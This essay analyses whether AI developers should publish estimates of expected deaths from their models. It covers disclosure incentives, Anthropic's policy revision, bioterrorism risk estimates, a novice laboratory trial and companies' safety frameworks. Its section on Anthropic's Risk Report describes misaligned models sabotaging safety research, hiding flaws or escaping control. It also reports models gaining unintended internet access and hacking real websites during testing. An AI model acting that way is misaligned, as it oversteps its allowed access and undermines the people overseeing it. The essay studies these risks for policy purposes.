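### Not knowing, and choosing not to know

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation that economists trace to this work is that managers can withhold bad news because outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

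Suppose that half of all labs have never estimated the deaths from their models, and that a lab that makes an estimate is equally likely to get 0, 100, 500 or 2,000. Suppose again that publishing an estimate carries no penalty of its own, so labs with any of the three lower figures publish. Of the labs that stay silent, four in five have no estimate and one in five is hiding a figure of 2,000. Observers therefore assume 920 deaths for a silent lab, less than half the figure that the most dangerous labs are hiding. If only one lab in ten had made an estimate, observers would assume about 690.

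If reputation were all that mattered, a lab would still do better to measure and keep quiet about the worst result. Observers will assume 920 deaths if it has no estimate. If it measures in secret, it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and observers will then assume only 380 on average.

A lab has a reason not to measure when a bad result would hurt it even if unpublished. An employee might leak the result, a court might later treat it as proof that the company knew, or the company's own policy might require it to stop. In this example, measuring improves the lab's expected reputation by the equivalent of 540 deaths, and the bad result comes up a quarter of the time. The lab would therefore prefer not to measure if the harm to it from a bad result exceeded the equivalent of 2,160 deaths. A long pause in a competitive industry might well do that much harm.

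A lab can test a model and still remain ignorant. It can run tests that are too easy to be informative, stop trying too early to draw out the model's full ability, or set the pass mark only after the results arrive.

### When a bad finding requires a pause

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside a company. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the kind of policy that Anthropic later adopted. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. That version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

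Writing in a personal capacity on the day of the release, Karnofsky said the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's risk assessment. People generally understood the policy to require that, at its higher capability levels, Anthropic protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

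Staff therefore knew that declaring a model above one of these thresholds could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call. His account is evidence that the pressure existed, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed a result. He also had an interest in defending a revision he had spent a year promoting, although a company employee gains little by admitting that its safety assessments were under pressure.

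Karnofsky's solution was to ensure that no particular conclusion would automatically force the company to stop, which he argued makes it easier to be honest. Under the old system, Anthropic had to argue that a model met the policy's conditions for release. A Risk Report, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains, only has to describe the risk, whatever it is.

Critics replied that the consequence was the point of having a threshold. thezvi wrote that, for outsiders, the safety levels existed to make Anthropic keep its commitments even when this was burdensome, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs a strong argument that a model is safe, but it judges the argument itself and could persuade itself that a weak one is strong if it badly wants to release the model.

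The commenter aysja drew a different conclusion from Karnofsky's evidence, arguing that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. thezvi agreed, but called it a graceful failure because Anthropic had at least noticed. thezvi also accepted that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block a release.

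The two sides largely agree about the incentive but disagree about what the threshold was achieving. Karnofsky did not believe any leading company would slow down much because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, the old threshold would have led to either a misleading finding of safety or a hurried change to the rules, and an honest report of high risk would be better than both. If the threshold would sometimes have stopped a dangerous release, removing it could lead to deaths that reporting the risk would not prevent.

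Karnofsky's account of the earlier ASL-3 safeguards suggests that a threshold works better when the company can meet its requirements. He thinks that without the policy, Anthropic's models would have been less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public requirement gave them a common goal. The higher levels did not have the same effect, because nobody knew how to meet their requirements in time.

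He also gives an example of disclosure working without a pause. Anthropic had published a report explaining why it believed its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. When staff later considered changing those safeguards or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The effect was modest, but it is the one supporters of acknowledgement hope for.

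Even without the pause, companies would have a reason to understate a risk, because a Risk Report that predicted many deaths could alarm customers, investors and regulators. Another remedy is for every company to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it is unsure whether a model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company that avoided measuring would have to add them anyway, so testing could only help it. But companies would then be tempted to read ambiguous results as reassuring, and results can stay ambiguous for a long time. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky said Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That temptation is another reason to want the outside auditors Greenblatt asked for.

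### Rivals, employees and governments

One company's bad news can lead others to reveal theirs. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and how waste management firms did the same after one of them, Chambers Development, took a write-off. Karnofsky hopes for something similar in AI, where outsiders would compare companies' Risk Reports and companies with weak reports would feel pressure to improve. But forecasts of deaths from AI misuse would be much harder to compare than loan losses.

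A company's openness can also give others a reason to stay quiet. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several parties who hold information that an audience wants. Under some conditions, if disclosing information hurts the party that does it, each party reveals less when it expects the others to reveal more. If concealing information hurts the party that does it, each reveals more when it expects the others to do so. General warnings about AI may discourage further disclosure in the first way. Once one lab has announced that current models can help amateurs build weapons, a second gains little by repeating it. But an estimate for a particular model makes rivals' silence look worse, as in the four-lab example. The specific figures Greenblatt requests would therefore put more pressure on other companies than another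 open letter about the dangers of AI.

Karnofsky thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity to catch up. A company that acknowledges expected deaths and releases the model anyway gives them less of that opportunity, but a rival could still advertise its own model as the safe one without having estimated the deaths it would cause.

Employees can check a company's public statements against what they see at work. After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, one critic said its staff had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A company that admits to expecting deaths may lose some of the employees who joined to make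 AI safer. It would probably lose more if they discovered it had hidden its estimate of the deaths, and they are also the people most able to leak it.

The effect on governments is harder to predict. Karnofsky expected a long period in which a company could not show that the risk was low but also could not convince others that it was high. He thought that a company that stopped work and raised the alarm in the political climate of early 2026 would look deluded. An estimate of expected deaths suits such a period better than a declaration of danger, because a company can report a 0.1% chance of catastrophe without claiming that one is coming.

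Officials might still wonder why the company was going ahead, and could decide that it didn't believe its own number or that no company can be careful until the law requires the same of its competitors. Karnofsky saw that the weakened policy invited both interpretations and thought both were mostly true. He wrote that the problem could not be left to the companies. Some readers wanted Anthropic to say this far more loudly, since political support for regulation depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public. One complained that such an important sentence came two-thirds of the way through a long post.

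### The charge that warnings are marketing

In the four-lab example, announcing a high number of expected deaths always hurts the company that does it. But some people in the industry and in government suspect that talk of danger helps AI companies, by making their products sound powerful or by encouraging rules that burden smaller competitors.

In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted companies to compete over safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. In reply, Amodei pointed out that the California AI safety law his company had supported exempted businesses with less than $500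 million in annual revenue.

Neither answer rules out a commercial motive. A law can spare small companies and still improve the reputation of the large company that supported it. Karnofsky's account from February 2026 is some evidence against such a motive, since he expected pausing and sounding an alarm to help Anthropic's rivals recruit staff and raise money. But he was explaining why Anthropic should not commit itself to doing so, and the warnings companies do give are those whose commercial consequences they have decided to accept.

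A warning's content is a better guide to whether it is marketing than the speaker's motives. "Our model is so capable that we had to build special safeguards" is an admission of danger and also a good advertisement. It would be much harder to sell a product by saying that it lacks a safeguard the company promised and that about 1,000 people may die as a result. The kind of acknowledgement Greenblatt proposed is therefore harder to dismiss as marketing than most of what companies say about danger.

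If some customers take a high death estimate as a sign of a powerful model, a company may be tempted to exaggerate the danger to them while playing it down to regulators. Silence would then no longer clearly indicate a high estimate, and an auditor would have to check for figures that are too high as well as too low.

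## How expected deaths are estimated, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Forecasters have no record of AI-assisted pandemics, so they have to estimate every factor in a calculation of expected deaths. Two careful people can easily reach totals that differ by a factor of ten.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In his essay on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Greenblatt estimated that releasing models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. His baseline was a world where nobody releases such models openly and companies keep their own versions behind good safeguards. The figure therefore covers all such models, and one company's release might add far fewer deaths.

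Most of the deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. The arithmetic is simple:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

0.33% × 30 million ≈ 100,000 deaths a year

COVID-sized pandemics alone would produce Greenblatt's total only if the added chance were about 0.33%, which is high for "somewhat more than 0.1%". Deadlier pandemics could make up the difference. He pointed out that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total, and that one attack might inspire others. He called the estimate quite uncertain but understood it to be similar to those of relevant experts, whose more formal models were not yet public.

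At 0.33% a year, the models would cause one such pandemic every 300 years on average, so the estimate is almost impossible to check against events. The chance of ten years without an attack of this kind is about 97% if the true figure is 0.33%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence for either figure over the other, although the higher one implies more than three times as many deaths.

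A reader checked Greenblatt's estimate differently, by comparing it with past deaths from epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, which would be about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would increase that by about 4%. The reader couldn't say whether this was too high or too low, but the estimate is at least not wildly out of scale with history.

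### Why he thought release might still save lives

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were that large. To match the cost, open release would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model without releasing its parameters.

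He argued for release because of a bigger danger, that AI systems might eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Outside researchers can retrain an open-weight model and study its internal workings, which might help them prevent a takeover. Open models would also show the public what AI can do.

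Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open release reduced that by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of deaths from bioterrorism. Someone who expected a takeover to kill only 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 80 to save as many. Nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000, and open release might even increase expected deaths, since Greenblatt also thought open models could help outsiders develop more powerful AI sooner.

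One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could keep their most capable models closed and researchers would lose little. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to safety research was uncertain and saw a substantial chance that more open models would make almost no difference. He also thought the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

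He called the expected deaths "a large tax in blood" and declined to campaign for such releases. His example suggests that the justification Greenblatt wants companies to publish may be harder to check than the death estimate. Past pandemics give some idea of how many people a new one might kill, but there is no comparable record of how much safety research an open model makes possible or how many lives that research saves.

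### The guess of 2,000 for gpt-oss-120b

When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He thought it about 25% likely that the model would turn out to fit OpenAI's description of a high biological, chemical or nuclear risk. He tentatively supported the release because he expected it to reduce deaths in the long run, but the expected bioterrorism deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly.

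A quarter of 100,000 is 25,000, so the model's lower capability cannot by itself explain a figure as small as 2,000. Other developers had already released capable open models, and Greenblatt said the toll would have been higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if the others were always at least as safe. His 2,000 is therefore an estimate of the additional deaths the release would cause, given the models already available.

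Readers criticized several parts of the estimate. One reader thought the model posed almost no risk, because it did well on public benchmarks but poorly on unfamiliar tests and often made things up. Greenblatt found this plausible and said he had looked only at the benchmarks. If the reader was right, the estimate of 2,000 was too high because it treated benchmark scores as real ability.

Another reader, who had worked in a biology laboratory, doubted that written tests could measure the danger. Much laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to write down, so a model might answer questions better than a virologist and still teach beginners poorly. Unlike a benchmark, an experiment with real beginners can show how well the model teaches them.

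A third objection, to the earlier essay, was that very few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier's contest for film-plot terrorist attacks produced plenty of ideas for causing great damage cheaply, yet real terrorists rarely attempt anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but replied that his low probabilities required only a few slightly competent attempts, and that it was hard to be confident there would be none.

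### Asking experts for probabilities

A survey can replace one person's judgement with that of many. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

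The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark behind Greenblatt's suspicions about o3. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies control only the jailbreak protections, so a company that adopted them could not claim the whole reduction.

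These are probabilities of an epidemic, and converting them into expected deaths requires another assumption, about how many people each epidemic would kill. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. That would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed the minimum of 100,000 people, or 360,000 if each killed 30 million, and a company could cite the same experts in support of either figure.

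The survey also showed how badly specialists can misjudge AI progress. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the condition for the 1.5% forecast had already been met. But experts who imagined an AI passing this test in the 2030s may have been picturing a system that was also more useful in other ways.

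### Building an estimate step by step

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled only one threat, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group using an engineered virus. His model combines six factors: the number of people in each of three educational groups, the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles to an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

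He then imagined an AI system that raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11% and also gave useful help with planning. The table shows his central estimates without new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | With the imagined AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
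| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths if one happens | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists and Righetti thought they would be less likely to try to cause one. He valued the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. In a further scenario, where AI also helped discover more dangerous viruses, the central estimate was about 52,000 deaths a year.

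Six specialists and five leading forecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate for the first scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and may have stayed close to his figures, which makes this agreement less reassuring. They still disagreed about individual parts of the model, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges did not overlap at all.

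The estimates became less certain as they moved from laboratory skill to consequences. The range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths. Better tests of AI models would mainly narrow the range for the number of capable people.

Setting the estimates side by side shows that they disagree about different things:

| Estimate | Event | Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens |
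|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A pandemic like COVID-19 | 0.33 points, if this explains his whole total | 30 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 1.2 points | At least 100,000 |
| Righetti | An epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.9 points | 2.5 million |

Righetti puts the probability of an epidemic nearly three times as high as Greenblatt does, but puts the death toll at one-twelfth of Greenblatt's figure. A company's estimate of expected deaths might be much lower than a critic's just because the company expects an epidemic to kill fewer people, even if they agree about what the model can do.

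### Rare disasters and the trouble with medians

Righetti compared several studies of death tolls from past epidemics, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Much of that average came from a small chance of an epidemic killing more than 100 million people. When he excluded these extreme cases, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Assumptions about disasters this large can therefore change the expected toll severalfold, and there are very few historical examples to base them on.

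A further problem is that Righetti's central figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, whereas expected deaths are an average. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and half of the results were higher and half lower. When a few results are enormous, the average can be far above the median. For example, if you think a release is equally likely to carry 1,000 or 100,000 expected deaths, your overall expectation is 50,500.

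If Righetti's uncertainty roughly follows a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten, the averages are about four times his medians. They would be around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 with the AI system. The difference between the averages would be about 50,000, compared with 12,000 between the medians, and much closer to Greenblatt's figure. A company could therefore understate the expected toll by a factor of four, using the same assumptions, if it published the difference between the medians.

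The parts of the calculation can also affect each other. In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising the share of graduates who try to one in a million gives fewer than 33,000. Doing both gives more than 100,000. If a model makes attacks easier and more people try because success looks likelier, a company that estimates these effects separately will understate the total.

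### Testing beginners in a laboratory

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI models help novices with biology, instead of guessing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had criticised the existing studies as immature, often speculative or limited in their methods. In the largest trial since then, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with leading AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

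Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants given almost no instructions attempted five tasks resembling the stages of building a virus. On the main measure, completing a core sequence of three tasks, four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). We can infer almost nothing from a difference of one person. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

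AI may still have helped with individual steps. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference could have been chance. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

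The trial is relevant to Greenblatt's complaint because participants could use o3, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, the models he had worried about. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers do not explain the result. The trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is also a reason not to apply the survey's 1.5% forecast to o3, which had passed the virology test but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory.

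But the trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, and only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Multiplying 6.6% by the upper limit of the direct comparison, also 2.62, gives about 17%. That would be a gain of more than 10 percentage points, about as large as the one in Righetti's scenario, though the comparison is rough because his scenario involves a harder task and different people.

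Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project, and gave participants only four hours of training in using AI. Real attackers might find the work harder because they would have to obtain everything themselves, or easier if they were more practised with AI or had more time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several more capable generations. A company assessing a newer model would need a new trial or a good reason to think the old result still applied.

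Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in the lab, whereas the experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon it would pass a difficult test. Someone who treats answering questions about lab work and teaching it as the same ability could easily make both errors.

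The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who responded again lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and the rest kept theirs the same. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

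Participants also considered a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast for an outbreak rose to 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk, because attackers would still need the intention to kill, a way to avoid detection and a virus that spreads. So even if uplift were measured perfectly, much of the death estimate would still depend on judgement.

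### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

Misuse by people is only one way AI could cause deaths. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 also considers misalignment, which it defines broadly as reasoning inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's guidelines. A misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation might sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code or escape its developer's control. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there is no past average to use as an estimate.

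Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards. It listed eight pathways to such harm, argued that other pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment added little, and divided what remained into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. For each kind, the calculation has the same form:

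expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic mostly described these factors in words instead of numbers. For example, known misalignment certainly exists, but Anthropic argued that it would do little catastrophic harm and that safeguards would probably catch it. The company rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

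In a review also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi accepted the formula as true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure its parts. The factors also depend on one another, which is a more serious problem. Most of Anthropic's argument assumes that its models cannot do much in secret, so staff would probably have noticed any dangerous misalignment. If that assumption is wrong, misalignment is more likely to exist and safeguards are less likely to stop it.

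To use invented numbers, suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and that its safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 1% of the remaining 10%, or 0.1% of the possible harm. But pervasive misalignment would remain unknown only if the company's monitoring had missed it, and in that case the safeguards might prevent just 20% of the harm. The expected harm would then be 0.8% of the possible harm, eight times as much. For this reason, thezvi rejected Anthropic's claim that it was somewhat likely to prevent the harm from this kind of misalignment.

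Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong hidden abilities. thezvi questioned whether the company would notice a problem, given that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review.

The model does not produce a number of deaths, and any number at this stage would be largely invented. But unlike a single rating, it lets critics identify which step they reject. For example, thezvi could accept that pervasive misalignment was unlikely while disputing that Anthropic would contain it. A company estimating deaths from bioterrorism could also set out its argument step by step, adding numerical ranges where evidence exists.

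### What an honest figure would contain

A company that published only "12,000 expected deaths" would tell the public very little. It should state the chance of an attack and the likely toll separately, because a 1% chance of a disaster requires different preparations from a steady series of small attacks. It should give a range and say whether its central figure is a median or an average. Using Righetti's numbers, the company could say that the yearly chance of an epidemic had risen from 0.15% to about 1%, that the most likely number of deaths was zero, and that its 90% range for expected deaths was 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

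The gap between Greenblatt's 100,000 and his 2,000 is a reason for a company to publish both the absolute and the marginal number of expected deaths. The company should also say which safeguards it has assumed, including whether it counts on DNA suppliers to stop attackers.

The time span matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. A release that adds 12,000 expected deaths a year would add 60,000 over five years if nothing else changed. The later figures might fall if defences improve, or rise if there are better tools for using the model or new research makes dangerous viruses easier to find. A company that can withdraw its model or add safeguards later could reasonably report a shorter period if it said what would prompt it to act.

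The company should list its assumptions, including how many people it expects to attempt an attack, the evidence behind its estimate of uplift, and the threats it has left out. Righetti excluded larger groups and governments, and none of the death estimates above includes AI-assisted cyberattacks. Anthropic's August report did not treat cyberattacks as a core threat either. thezvi understood the argument that cyberattacks might not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

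Finally, the company should say how many expected deaths would change its decision. Suppose it expects a release to save 20,000 lives a year. The release seems justified if it adds 12,000 deaths, as Righetti's medians imply, but not if it adds about 50,000, as the averages from the same model imply.

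## What companies have promised to say, and what they have said

The evaluation group METR wrote in 2023 that a developer that goes ahead despite danger should say so explicitly and be accountable for it. Developers' policies since then mostly promise less. They require companies to disclose some facts about dangerous models, but no company appears to have promised to publish the deaths it expects.

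### Promises by OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 comes closest to the situation Greenblatt had in mind. If OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response to a rival, it must first confirm that the danger from rivals has really changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

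The condition about overall risk limits what the public could learn from such an announcement. Suppose OpenAI wanted to drop a safeguard and expected 2,000 more deaths as a result. The clause would allow the change only if OpenAI judged that those deaths did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Any acknowledgement under the clause would therefore come with a reassurance that the change added little harm.

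OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 rules out deployment if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. A company that follows this rule never knowingly releases a model above those levels, so it doesn't need to promise what it will say about such a release unless it raises the level of risk it accepts.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 emphasizes informing governments more than the public. If a model reaches one of the company's critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. Meta's framework from the same month commits the company to withhold a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the danger, and to stop developing a critical one. Meta calls a model critical only if it would uniquely enable an attack, so a model might not qualify if a rival's were equally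 dangerous. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, the company's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This limit measures how often the model refuses and doesn't estimate how many people might die.

### What Anthropic has promised

In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether and why the benefits justify it. Greenblatt had asked for much the same, along with a numerical estimate.

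The promise covers only catastrophic risks, Anthropic's term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The hypothetical release discussed earlier is expected to kill about 2,000 people, either through many small attacks or through a small chance of a pandemic. The pandemic risk clearly belongs in a Risk Report, but the small attacks may not, so Anthropic could keep its promise without mentioning the deaths they would cause, even though those deaths are almost certain.

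Anthropic also decides for itself when a risk is significant. It has further duties if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk. It must then compare its safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

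None of these duties applies while Anthropic rates the risk as low. This recreates, in a much milder form, the pressure Karnofsky described under the old policy. If the company rated the risk as high, it would no longer have to stop work, but it would have to write a more awkward report and perhaps seek a vote from people who could refuse.

Anthropic will publish a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets that description. For other models, the public may have to wait until after the release, when the next Risk Report is published, to read an analysis.

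The policy gives four reasons for removing material from the public version: legal obligations to keep something confidential, intellectual property, privacy, and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. The danger of misuse would cover most details of a missing safeguard, but would probably not cover an overall death estimate. The legal reason concerns duties of secrecy, such as those under export controls and contracts, and the list does not include fear of being sued. But Anthropic gives these reasons only as examples, so it could remove a passage for another reason without breaking the policy, though it would still have to disclose that it had removed something.

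Anthropic also promised to either keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations from them, and this promise turned out to matter more than the others.

### Claude Opus 4

One of Greenblatt's readers was puzzled that Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains results that help explain the difference.

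In the bioweapon-planning trial that Greenblatt had criticised, participants had two days to draft plans. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, people using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70%.

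Opus 4 therefore fell short of the threshold, and every participant who used it made critical mistakes. But Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either side of Opus 4's 63% score, so the top of its range was 76%, compared with 53% for Sonnet 4. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. Anthropic deserves some credit for not using the 63% score to justify skipping the safeguards.

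These figures partly address Greenblatt's complaint, because outsiders can now see how close each model came to the pass mark. The table does not include a reason for setting the mark at 2.8 rather than, say, 2. Anthropic also wrote in the same report that it was still significantly uncertain about the real danger from Opus 4, because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much practical know-how matters, and its tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

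Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards, since the leading models get those safeguards anyway. That is sensible for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but estimating deaths requires knowing how far above the threshold the model is, and the policy gave Anthropic little reason to find out.

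### OpenAI's cybersecurity releases

OpenAI took a similar precaution with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, treating it as having reached the company's High level for cybersecurity and applying the corresponding safeguards (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026).

By August OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the company was slowing the release because it could not rule out that the model had cyber abilities at the next level, Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

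Almost four weeks before it began releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model might cross the safety threshold, so outsiders could object before the decision was final. Anthropic's periodic reports often cannot provide that opportunity. However, OpenAI's announcement also served as an advertisement for Astra's abilities, and it included no estimate of how many people might die if the restrictions failed.

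### The first Risk Report

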